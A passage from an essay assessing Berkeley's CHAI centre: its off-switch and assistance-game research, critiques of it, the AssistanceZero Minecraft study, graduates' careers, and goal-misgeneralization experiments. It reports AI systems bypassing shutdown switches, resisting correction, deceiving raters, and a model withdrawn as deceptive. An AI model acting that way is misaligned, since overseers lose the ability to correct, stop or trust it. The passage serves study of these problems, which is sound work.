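Adding an off switch doesn't fix this, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey a shutdown order. Carey then tried hard-coding obedience to the switch. The human could now give the safe order, followed by a shutdown order that only a faulty machine would need, and the average rose to 0.9. But the losses returned if the machine could bypass the switch. Rewarding the machine for shutting down made it shut down when it was working properly. A reward exactly large enough to make it indifferent to shutdown worked only if bypassing the switch put the machine at some disadvantage. The machine bypassed the switch if doing so brought even a trivial benefit, such as being able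 to use the switch's parts for something else.

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), center researchers Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had already proposed a safeguard against such errors. A robot would obey every order for a trial period while it checked whether its model of the human predicted those orders, and it would go on obeying if the predictions were poor. Carey replied that the check itself could be broken. He imagined a machine that cannot tell two actions apart. It records the human as choosing "the action" every time, scores its predictions as perfect, and then always performs the worse of the two.

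Carey wanted a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, which would work even if the rest of the system was full of mistakes. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so he was objecting to relying on uncertainty alone. The center accepted his argument, at least in part. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which the center lists among its own outputs, cites Carey for the point that a machine with badly specified uncertainty can still resist correction. Yet two years later, Russell wrote without qualification in a progress report that machines built on the three principles "allow themselves to be switched off."

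Yudkowsky's institute raised another objection, the problem of fully updated deference. A machine can learn what people want by letting a human press a switch, but there may be better ways, such as watching people, reading what they have written and running experiments. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it has "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is properly uncertain about the color but has no uncertainty about making paperclips.

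The off-switch paper already contained a partial reply. A machine that has correctly learned what people want should ignore a mistaken order, as the self-driving car should ignore the toddler. But the critics wanted an off switch for the case where the machine has learned the wrong thing, and they doubted that anyone could specify the learning process well enough to rule this out. Here their objection becomes the same as Carey's. More evidence should usually bring the machine closer to people's true preferences if those are among the possibilities it considers, and losing the incentive to defer then does little harm. If they aren't, more evidence can make the machine confident in a wrong answer at the same time as it stops deferring to people.

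A machine may be unable to identify a person's goal from their behavior even when the true goal is among those it considers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers cases where the same action is best for two different goals. For example, someone who walks to the kitchen may want tea or coffee. A machine that assumes people act as if it weren't there can't become sure of the right goal from that action, however rational the person is. In the paper's remedy, which is in the spirit of the original assistance game, the human picks an action that distinguishes the goals, and the machine interprets it as a signal.

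These objections refute the claim that uncertainty is enough to keep a machine under control, but not the weaker claim that a machine is easier to correct while it is uncertain and still learning.

In 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland made a more practical complaint, arguing that the theory describes what goal a machine should have but not how to give a deep neural network that goal. In an assistance game, the designer writes down the possible preferences and their probabilities. Nobody does this for a large language model. Training adjusts an enormous number of parameters until the model's outputs score well, and very different networks could produce the same outputs on the training examples. One network might actually represent uncertainty about people's preferences, while another might only behave that way on the examples it had seen. This problem mattered more each year, as almost all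 the leading systems came to be deep networks. In response, the center tried training a network inside an assistance game, but it did not do this at any scale until 2025.

### How far the idea spread

Russell's textbook gave him an unusual way to spread the new model. The fourth edition, which includes it, came out in April 2020. *The Professor's Paradox* (2025), a profile on a personal website, reports that more than 1,500 universities were using the book as of 2023 and that it had over 59,000 citations. These figures reflect the book's audience more than its effect. The book has been the standard introduction since 1995, so most of the citations probably have nothing to do with assistance games, and a student who reads about a method in a course may never use it.

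Researchers outside Berkeley have built on the papers, including Benavoli and his co-authors in Dublin and Lugano. But the center's own researchers have openly acknowledged how little work has been done. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) asked why assistance games "remain a poorly studied method for training AI assistants." They wrote that earlier experiments used small two-dimensional grids, around ten or fewer possible goals, and tasks such as collecting lemons. Researchers had largely dismissed the approach for anything complex.

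Assistance games are hard to apply, partly because solving them takes so much computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows the goal. Its method also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. It could handle larger problems, but nothing close to a conversation. Assistance games are also hard to apply because the robot needs a model of how people behave, and if the model is bad, the robot will misread them.

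Meanwhile, AI companies settled on a simpler method for learning what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward function to their choices and then train the model to score well under it.

Rohin Shah and his colleagues at the center worked out how the two approaches are related in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, the workshop paper that shared a prize in 2020. Methods like RLHF have two stages, in which the machine first learns a reward function from human feedback and then acts to maximize it. Shah and his colleagues showed that this is equivalent to an assistance game in which all communication has to happen before the machine starts to act. Without that restriction, the machine can do things that a two-stage learner can't. For example, a robot that has to bake a pie while its owner is out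 can make the crust, which it needs for any filling, and ask about the filling later. It can also wait to ask a question until the answer matters.

This result supports Russell's claim that his model is the more general one. It doesn't show that the companies were using his model without knowing it, or that they got RLHF from the center. RLHF follows the third principle, since it treats human judgments as evidence. But it usually reduces that evidence to a single reward function and trains the model to maximize it, without accounting for how wrong the function may be. This makes RLHF closer to the standard model with a learned objective than to an assistance game.

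Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a model trained on human ratings can earn a good rating by fooling the rater. It also has little incentive to ask a clarifying question that would improve its reply two turns later, because developers usually collect ratings for single replies. In an assistance game, they argue, the reward depends on what the person really wanted, so deceiving them doesn't increase it.

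### The Minecraft experiment

*AssistanceZero* was the first serious attempt to show that assistance games could work at scale. Cassidy Laidlaw and seven others at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, published it at ICML in 2025. Their assistance game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things from blocks. The human has a plan for a house. The assistant can't see the plan, but can move around and place or break blocks. Each correct block earns both players a point, and each mistake loses them a point. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier studies had fewer than 20.

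The team first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. After several adjustments, including rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, it still built only about 7% of the house. The researchers noted that with this reward the setup was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

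The researchers had more success after they separated prediction from action. AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero has the rules and a full view of the board, but the Minecraft assistant isn't given the goal, so they trained a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The assistant then searches for moves that work well under those predictions. With a simulated human, it built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from about 200 to 158.

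The simulated human had to be realistic too. The team recorded five people in 18 building sessions, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. Simulations that assumed near-perfect rationality built much faster than real people and predicted their moves badly. Pure imitations predicted people's moves well but built too slowly because small errors accumulated. A mixture of imitation and planning worked best.

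Laidlaw's team then compared assistants that had been through different kinds of training, this time with the better simulated human:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the human took |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts human moves, like code autocomplete | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

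Tests with real people gave similar results. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when they corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others.

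This is good evidence that assistance games can work in a problem far too large for the earlier methods, but weaker evidence that they are better than what companies do. The researchers did not test against full RLHF, because it is hard to judge whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. The imitation-trained assistant corresponds only to the stage before RLHF. The experiment also did not test the safety claims that had made the theory attractive. It measured how much the assistant helped, but not whether it would accept being switched off or how it behaved when its model of the human was badly wrong.

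The researchers also sketched a version for language models, which they left to future work. Messages would replace blocks, one model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests that the user can't see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

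### Successors in 2026

Some of that work appeared within 18 months. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the assistance game to agents that run on language models and may take actions as well as talk. The hidden parameter θ is now a plain-language description of what the user intends. The agent must decide whether to ask a question or continue with the task. As in the off-switch game, an answer is worth waiting for if it might change what the agent does. To estimate this, the agent uses a language model to simulate the user's replies. The researchers evaluated the agent with a different simulated user, so that it couldn't succeed merely by having a perfect model of its test partner. That is a sensible precaution, though results with a simulated user may not carry over to real people.

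Russell's own group has gone back to theory. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a human and an assistant who play the same game over and over while the human's preferences change. Neither knows at first how the other will respond, so they have to develop a shared code. The researchers, Russell among them, compared the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight. They gave the first efficient algorithms that provably approach 1 − 1/e of that ideal, or about 63%. (Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the chance of human error.)

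Over T rounds, the shortfall from the 63% mark grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the two players agree on a code in advance, the shortfall grows only with √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is a hundredth of a point per round with a code, compared with a tenth without one.

The paper also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. An assistant could still do much better in a particular game, since worst-case results often involve unusual problems. The assumptions about the human are more troubling. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm, which real users won't do. The sequence of preferences also has to be fixed before play begins, so the theorem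 doesn't cover an assistant that influences what people want, which is what Russell complained social media systems did.

Ten years after the first paper, assistance games were still an active research topic, and mainstream conferences had accepted some of the work. Much of the effort to make the games practical still came from Berkeley. The 2026 papers adapted the idea to language models or proved its basic properties, early work that comes before an industry adopts a method.

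### Russell's remarks in October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Russell commented on OpenAI's decision to abandon the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, which tests had shown to be deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

The fullest public account of the interview is *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA. Russell said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people had come to believe that the only solution was a machine perfectly aligned with humans, one that knew exactly what they wanted and helped them get it. He called such perfect alignment unattainable. He also objected to the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run.

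Russell was repeating his original argument, although the headline makes it sound as if he was giving up. He was rejecting the hope of getting the objective right in advance, as he had in 2016. An assistance game starts from the premise that the machine does not know exactly what people want.

His remarks are more discouraging about adoption, since he did not describe an industry that had moved on from the standard model. He described that model much as he always had. He said it worked in the laboratory, where a robot that could only roll around the building might safely follow an order to go to the elevator, but he expected it to fail for powerful systems in the outside world. He criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow the pace of AI development and called instead for governments to require certification before a model goes on sale, as they do for passenger aircraft.

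Russell's demand for certification proves little by itself, because it would be reasonable even if every company had adopted his model. The research literature is better evidence, and it supports his view. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, described pretraining followed by imitation and RLHF as the dominant way to train general assistants, and offered assistance games as a possible replacement. The center had got its idea into major conferences and the field's standard textbook, but had not persuaded the leading developers to replace the standard model.

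## Where the center's students and professors went

AI companies did not adopt assistance games, but several hired people who had worked on them. Training students was a separate part of the center's plan, and it could succeed whether or not Russell's new model was widely adopted.

### What the graduates do now

As of September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* listed 15 former PhD students. Five worked at large AI companies, five at AI safety nonprofits and two at other firms, and three were professors. The list is incomplete and partly out of date. Scott Emmons, who earned a PhD under Russell and works at Google DeepMind, is listed as an affiliate instead. Seven people who started in 2019 or 2020 are still listed as current students, but most have probably finished, since the 13 graduates with known dates took about five and a half years on average.

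Russell's 2023 progress report lists two more graduates: Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paria Rashidinejad, who stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc. Berkeley's main AI laboratory, BAIR, included two of Russell's students in its showcase of 2026 PhD graduates: Hanlin Zhu, who went to OpenAI, and Niklas Lauffer, who went to Google DeepMind (BAIR, 2026).

| Latest known job | On the center's list | Added | Total |
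|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) | Emmons, Lauffer, Zhu | 8 |
| AI safety nonprofit | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | – | 5 |
| Professor | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) | Bajcsy | 4 |
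| Other firm | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) | – | 2 |
| Postdoc | – | Rashidinejad | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Some of these people will move again. Fisac worked at the self-driving car company Waymo before Princeton hired him. Gilbert and Gates first took postdocs, at Cornell Tech and Stanford respectively. A count made in 2021 would have put them in the bottom row, so the 2026 graduates' first jobs are a poor guide to where they will end up.

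A job at an AI company also isn't necessarily in AI safety. Of the eight people at large companies, only Shah and Toyer have job descriptions that mention a safety team. Milli works in a group at Meta that studies AI and society, and has measured the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm. This work is close to Russell's worry about social media, but not to his worry about machines that resist correction. Dennis worked on generating training environments automatically, which can make AI agents more reliable and more capable. Zhu studied how language models reason and how to improve their reasoning, and OpenAI would want to hire someone with that background even if alignment centers didn't exist.

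At least eight of the 20 appear to work on AI safety: the five at nonprofits, plus Shah, Toyer and Hadfield-Menell. Emmons and Lauffer did safety research as students and may bring the number to ten. The other three professors are harder to classify because they mostly work on robots that interact safely with people. The center counts that work as part of its subject, but many alignment researchers would not.

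### Four careers

Rohin Shah started his PhD in 2014 in program synthesis, getting computers to write programs. He joined the center in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building aligned AI was important. His dissertation was about how a machine can learn what people want from the state they have left the world in. For example, if a vase is still standing in the middle of a room that people have walked through every day for years, a robot can infer, without being told, that they have been taking care not to knock it over. Shah also wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research and led the workshop paper that worked out how assistance games relate to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

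Shah now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, according to his profile on FAR.AI's website. Google DeepMind uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah said he expected to notice problems before they arose, and that researchers could already make progress on hard ones such as overseeing systems more capable than people. Russell thinks the industry has the wrong model of AI and should replace it, whereas Shah's job is to make Google's systems safer whatever model they follow.

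In September 2026, the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind had just launched, published an essay by Shah and Anca Dragan, one of the center's founding professors. They want developers to keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, readable so that people can monitor it for signs of scheming and deception. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, they criticized OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning. They feared that competition would weaken companies' incentive to improve, and thought regulation could help. They also thought developers could keep building more capable models as long as they designed transparency in.

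That argument doesn't require a machine to be uncertain about what people want, since a model with a fixed objective could also have perfectly readable reasoning. One of Google DeepMind's safety leaders came from the center, but this evidence suggests he has not brought the center's main idea to his work there.

Adam Gleave arrived in 2017 with a master's degree in machine learning from Cambridge. He spent part of his doctorate studying how to compare reward functions. Two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still produce the same behavior, for example when one is always double the other. Gleave developed a measure of distance that ignores such differences. Researchers can use it to check a learned reward function against the intended one without first training a system on each. He also showed that an opponent whose moves look almost random can make a trained game-playing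 system fail, and he later helped apply the same kind of attack to superhuman Go programs.

Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, does research, organizes events and runs programs to bring people into the field. According to *AI in 2025* (2025), it gathered more than 150 researchers and policymakers in Washington in mid-2025 for a conference on technical ideas for AI policy. So he is still building the field, but outside a university. He told Transformer that academic computer science isn't structured to support training frontier models. His attacks on game-playing systems have more in common with security testing than with assistance games, but they supported one of Russell's broader arguments, that nobody should trust a deep network just because it seems to work.

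Dylan Hadfield-Menell has stayed closest to the center's original questions. After a master's at MIT, he began his PhD at Berkeley in 2013, and his research turned toward AI safety there. He was first author of the original paper on assistance games and of the paper on the off switch. In his thesis, he compared alignment to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one person delegates a task to another whose interests may differ. He became an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021.

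A year later Hadfield-Menell published a paper at ICML with his old advisers, Russell and Dragan, and the center's student Micah Carroll. It was about recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Such a system can raise its score by changing what users want instead of giving them what they already want. The paper covered how to estimate these changes and penalize the system for causing them. This extended the theory of assistance games, which in its basic form leaves the problem out because it treats a person's preferences as fixed.

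Lawrence Chan worked on forecasting with the psychologist Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania before coming to Berkeley, where Dragan and Russell supervised him. As a student he studied how to model people who don't act rationally, including the kind of human error that the off-switch paper had assumed. He then went to Redwood Research, where he studied the inner workings of neural networks and how to train them to withstand attacks. Since January 2023 he has been at METR, which evaluates frontier models. CHAI lists him among its alumni but describes him as still pursuing the PhD, so he evidently took the job before he finished.

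An evaluator at METR doesn't need a theory of how machines should be designed, and Chan's later papers have little to do with assistance games. One of them, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, restated the case for worrying about alignment in terms of deep networks, which critics said the center's theory neglected. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was in the center's first group of interns in 2017.

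### How much was the center's doing

These careers might look impressive even if the center had changed none of them, because it may have selected people who were going to work on AI safety anyway. It may instead have given people skills, interests and contacts that changed what they did, and only those changes count as its effect on their careers.

The three professors on the center's own list are weak evidence of its influence, because all three were already PhD students at Berkeley when it opened in 2016. Sadigh began in 2012 and graduated within about a year of the opening, and Hadfield-Menell and Fisac began in 2013. The center may still have helped them toward alignment. For example, it gave Fisac collaborators for a paper on assistance games in which the human deliberately acts like a teacher.

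Several later students were already committed to AI safety when they arrived. Filan had worked with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and others on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals to make them easier to achieve. Erik Jenner was a master's student in Amsterdam who wanted to use his career to help ensure that AI has a positive impact. He interned at the center before starting a PhD there, as did Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li. Hiring interns first is a sensible way to choose doctoral students, since professors can see how able and serious they are, but it also means that the students were unusual before they began the PhD.

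Shah's case is the best evidence that the center had a real effect. He was three years into a PhD on program synthesis, and most people in that position finish what they started. He was already convinced of the case for alignment work before he joined, so the center may not have persuaded him. But it clearly gave him a place to do that work and advisers who would accept a dissertation on it, as Open Philanthropy had hoped it would for committed researchers. Without the center, Shah might have finished his original thesis and turned to alignment afterward, or not at all.

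A few biographies can't show whether the center led its graduates to work on safety, but a good comparison group could. The best group would be applicants the center almost admitted, because they would have had similar ability and interest in the subject. Researchers would need to compare what both groups were doing five or ten years later. If 10 of 20 graduates were working on safety, and so were 8 of 20 applicants who had narrowly missed a place, the center would deserve credit for about two of those ten graduates' careers.

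Comparing the center's students with people who missed out on a place would measure the value of this center, not of alignment PhDs in general, because some of those who missed out would have joined other alignment groups. Measuring the value of alignment PhDs would require a comparison with people who could not find any alignment adviser. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

BAIR's class of 2026 offers a much cruder comparison. Besides Russell's two students, the showcase includes 35 people, 18 of whom named the organization they were joining. Of those 18, four were going to companies that develop general-purpose AI models (Anthropic, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI) and none to a safety nonprofit, whereas five of the center's 20 graduates work at one. The center's students seem to make different choices from other Berkeley AI students, but that would be expected under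 either explanation. Both of Russell's 2026 students went to large companies, much like their classmates.

### What the destinations mean for the academic route

Thirteen of the 20 graduates went to large AI companies or safety nonprofits, where those who work on safety contribute to it directly. The center's training has therefore mostly supplied staff for direct safety work. This is a success if the aim is safer AI, but it does less to change what machine learning departments teach and reward.

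Graduates' jobs are easier to trace than their influence on developers' decisions. Shah's senior job at Google gives him a better chance of such influence than any other graduate has, but it doesn't show that Google has delayed or changed a model because of his team. Members of a safety team can also leave worried. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (September 2026) reported that Josh Engels had left the company's AGI safety team and was warning of immense harm from AI within five years.

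Only graduates who become professors can extend the center's influence by training PhD students of their own, and some have started to. Sadigh left Berkeley for Stanford in 2017 and supervised Erdem Bıyık, who finished a PhD there in 2022. Bıyık then spent a year as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan and became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. At MIT, Hadfield-Menell advised Julian Yocum, who started a PhD at the center in 2024. The process is slow. Eleven years passed between the start of Sadigh's PhD and her student's appointment as a professor.

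Research may also drift from AI safety toward robotics as people leave the center. Bıyık studies how robots can learn actively from human feedback, which fits Russell's principle that human behavior is evidence of what people want. But a student of his could spend a whole career improving robots and never think about losing control of AI. Fisac has argued that designing safe robots now will provide insights into the long-term problem, and if he is right, this drift matters less.

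Only four of the 20 became professors. Adding two former postdocs, Bıyık and Karthika Mohan, brings the center's total to six. Russell's 2022 report counted Mohan's appointment at Oregon State University among the jobs of six students who had completed PhDs at the center, but she had earned her PhD at UCLA. Henry Manne's fellowships in law and economics placed about half of their fellows in academic jobs, but AI companies were not competing to hire those fellows.

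### Professors and staff who moved to companies

A professor who joins an AI company can influence it without waiting for students to graduate. Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind as director of AI safety and alignment. Her FAR.AI profile also lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley, so she has not left the university entirely.

Dragan still works on one of the center's main questions, how to help a person whose goal is unknown, along with problems that matter to a company with a frontier model. The online bibliography *Anca D. Dragan* includes *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on monitoring chains of thought, and one on training language-model agents to empower people, all from 2025. There was a precedent for the empowerment work at the center in 2020, when Dragan, Abbeel and others proposed that a machine could assist someone by increasing their control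 over what happens next. This can help even when the machine hasn't worked out what the person is trying to do.

It's hard to say how much the center contributed to Dragan's move. She trained as a roboticist, and years of alignment research with Russell's group probably made her a more plausible safety director. But she had co-written the first paper on assistance games before the center opened, so she might have built much the same record without it.

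Such moves weaken the academic route because a professor with a senior job at a company has less time for students. Dragan co-supervised Hadfield-Menell, Chan and Carroll. Two newer assistant professors on the center's faculty list, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, mainly study healthcare, inequality and public health, so they seem unlikely to take over supervising students who want to work on alignment.

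People have moved between the center and companies since the center was founded. Pieter Abbeel, another founding professor, was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 and continued as a Berkeley professor afterward. Rosie Campbell went from assistant director of the center to OpenAI, and then to run the nonprofit Eleos AI Research. Alex Turner interned at the center while doing a PhD at Oregon State, returned as a research fellow in 2022, and then joined an alignment team at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has hired at least six people from the center, including Turner, Dragan and the four graduates.

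### PhDs compared with shorter programs

People can now start working on AI safety without a PhD. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers as mentors. ERA runs a summer fellowship, and GovAI, which works on AI governance, takes visitors for up to a year. A student who entered the center in 2020 chose a research area before ChatGPT existed. These shorter programs can respond quickly when AI changes, so someone who joined a summer program in 2026 could start with that year's models.

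Applications to MATS increased roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and by late 2025 it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A shortage of interested people is therefore no longer a good reason to fund another center, though it was a stronger one in 2016.

The short programs are also cheaper per person. If a month of training cost the same in both settings, a donor could put 22 people through a three-month program for the price of one five-and-a-half-year PhD. The center's cost per student is hard to work out. Open Philanthropy gave it about $17.7 million in three grants, or nearly $900,000 for each of the 20 known graduates, but that money also paid for postdocs, staff, workshops and students who haven't finished yet. Some students also had fellowships from elsewhere. Cassidy Laidlaw, who led the Minecraft experiment, had one from the US defense department.

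However, the donor's grants to the center also pay for research, since each doctoral student produces several years of it. Three months is enough to try out a research question and meet people in the field, which may be all that someone who already has the technical skills needs. It is rarely enough to learn to set a team's direction, and it doesn't qualify anyone for a professorship.

Short programs report that they place people well. In 2025, alumni of GovAI's programs went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. None of the center's 20 known graduates works for a government. But GovAI's placements, like the center's, may not be due to its teaching. A program that can choose from a large pool will choose people who were likely to get good jobs anyway, so the more selective it is, the less its placements show about its teaching.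 MATS has many more applicants than places, so it would be an ideal program for tracking the careers of people who narrowly missed out.

Many people do both a PhD and a short program. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists PhD students from Harvard and Cambridge who spent the summer working on AI safety. For a student whose department has no alignment professor, a fellowship like this may be the easiest way into the subject.

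Short programs also rely on people with long research training. Filan is a research manager at MATS, and Owain Evans, an affiliate of the center with a PhD from MIT, has mentored MATS researchers. Each mentor can take a limited number of people, and training a new mentor takes years. Companies and nonprofits train some mentors on the job, but if a shortage of mentors limits MATS, each additional PhD who becomes one could let it train several more people.

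## Two other university groups, led by David Krueger and Sam Bowman

The Berkeley center offered its discipline a new theory of AI. David Krueger and Sam Bowman set up smaller university groups without such a theory, and they gave different reasons for working in academia. Krueger wants other researchers to support agreements not to build or release some AI systems. Bowman wanted researchers who study language to work on safety problems themselves, because their models were becoming so powerful.

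### Krueger's argument for restraint

Krueger earned his PhD at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and became an assistant professor at Cambridge. He has since returned to Mila and the University of Montreal. His MATS profile, *David Krueger*, lists education, outreach, governance and advocacy alongside technical research as ways he tries to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

In an interview while he was at Cambridge, Krueger said he didn't think anyone could solve alignment. Researchers could keep getting better at it, but he doubted they would reach the very high standard that humanity's survival requires. He thought people would therefore have to agree at some point not to develop or not to deploy a certain kind of system. That would take support from far more people, in academia and the wider world, than the few who were already convinced.

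In a talk at the end of 2023, he gave more reasons, including that a developer keeps the profit from a risky system while everyone shares the danger. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) gave the example of a system that might earn its owner a billion dollars and have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. He expected that if such systems existed, people would probably use them until disaster struck. This is less obvious than it sounds, because at those odds it would take about 700,000 independent gambles before a catastrophe became as likely as not. But the incentive he described would be the same if the risk were one in a hundred.

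Krueger also argued that partial progress on alignment could increase the danger. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they want. But companies have a strong incentive to deploy a somewhat better one that does useful work, even though it still can't be trusted. Even complete success would leave open the question of whose wishes the system followed. A system that obeyed only its developer could make that developer extremely powerful, while one that obeyed every user might lead to something close to anarchy.

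A common objection to pausing AI is that computer chips would pile up in the meantime, so progress would leap forward when the pause ended. Krueger replied that developers could make a much bigger leap at any time by taking people out of their decisions. An organization may need weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while a machine might need milliseconds. A developer that insists on human judgment would therefore be at an enormous disadvantage.

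If Krueger is right, a university group may do more good through the people it persuades than through its discoveries. But he also drew a discouraging comparison with climate change, saying that scientists had agreed about it for roughly 40 years and inviting his audience to look at the results. AI safety lacked even that agreement in 2023. Wide academic support might therefore be necessary for restraint but not sufficient.

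Krueger ran his group in a way that suits this aim. He had seven PhD students at Cambridge and let them choose their own projects instead of giving them a research agenda. He hired talented people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem. A professor who expects no complete technical solution has less to lose from this approach than one with a promising solution, who would do better to give each student a piece of it. Letting students spread out may also produce respected researchers in several parts of machine learning who can explain the risks to their colleagues. The drawback is that seven separate projects are less likely to add up to a method that a lab could adopt.

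### The coin experiment

A paper Krueger co-wrote shows how a worry from online forums can become ordinary machine learning research. The worry is that a system could learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward exactly the right behavior. It would score well in training because its goal and the intended one happened to call for the same actions there, but in a new situation the two goals could call for different actions.

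Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game that other researchers already used. The player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only way to score. The team trained an AI agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

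Goal misgeneralization differs from an ordinary failure, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting gets stuck or dies. An agent that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal can do much more harm. To separate the two cases, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path τ. Either something with a goal produced it, with probability p_agt(τ), or something following fixed rules without a goal did, with probability p_dev(τ). They defined goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new setting and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). On a small grid, their method gave a 99.99% probability of a goal to paths that headed for the wrong place, and under 7% to paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger problems, so the definition is more useful for clarifying the idea than for testing a commercial system.

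To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates how well the game is going gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. That part had therefore learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses the agent's actions.

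Other games produced similar results. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent scored only by opening chests, but had trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, including ones it didn't need.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the coin experiment in *CoinRun*, which gives a sense of the effect's size. They trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because it often ran into the coin by accident. The small difference probably came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Armstrong worked for a company that was promoting its own method, which reached 71.70%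 after it had explored some of the new levels and a person had picked the right goal from two candidates. The company had a reason to make its method look good, but less reason to distort the comparison between the standard agent and the crude program.

The fault was easy to fix in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and six co-authors, replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Later work, including *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), has compared training methods that might prevent the problem. All these remedies are easiest to apply when the designer knows which feature to vary. That feature is obvious in the coin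 game, but the designer of a general-purpose system may not know what the system has confused with the intended goal.

### What Krueger added to it

The idea came from outside Krueger's group, and people had discussed it on public forums since at least 2016. Two of the games came from suggestions on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Langosco and Jack Koch each thought of demonstrating the idea in an experiment. A program called the AI Safety Camp brought the first authors together, and both it and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the work. Krueger joined after they had posted a first version online. He proposed the formal definition and one of the maze experiments, and did much of the writing. ICML published the paper in 2022.

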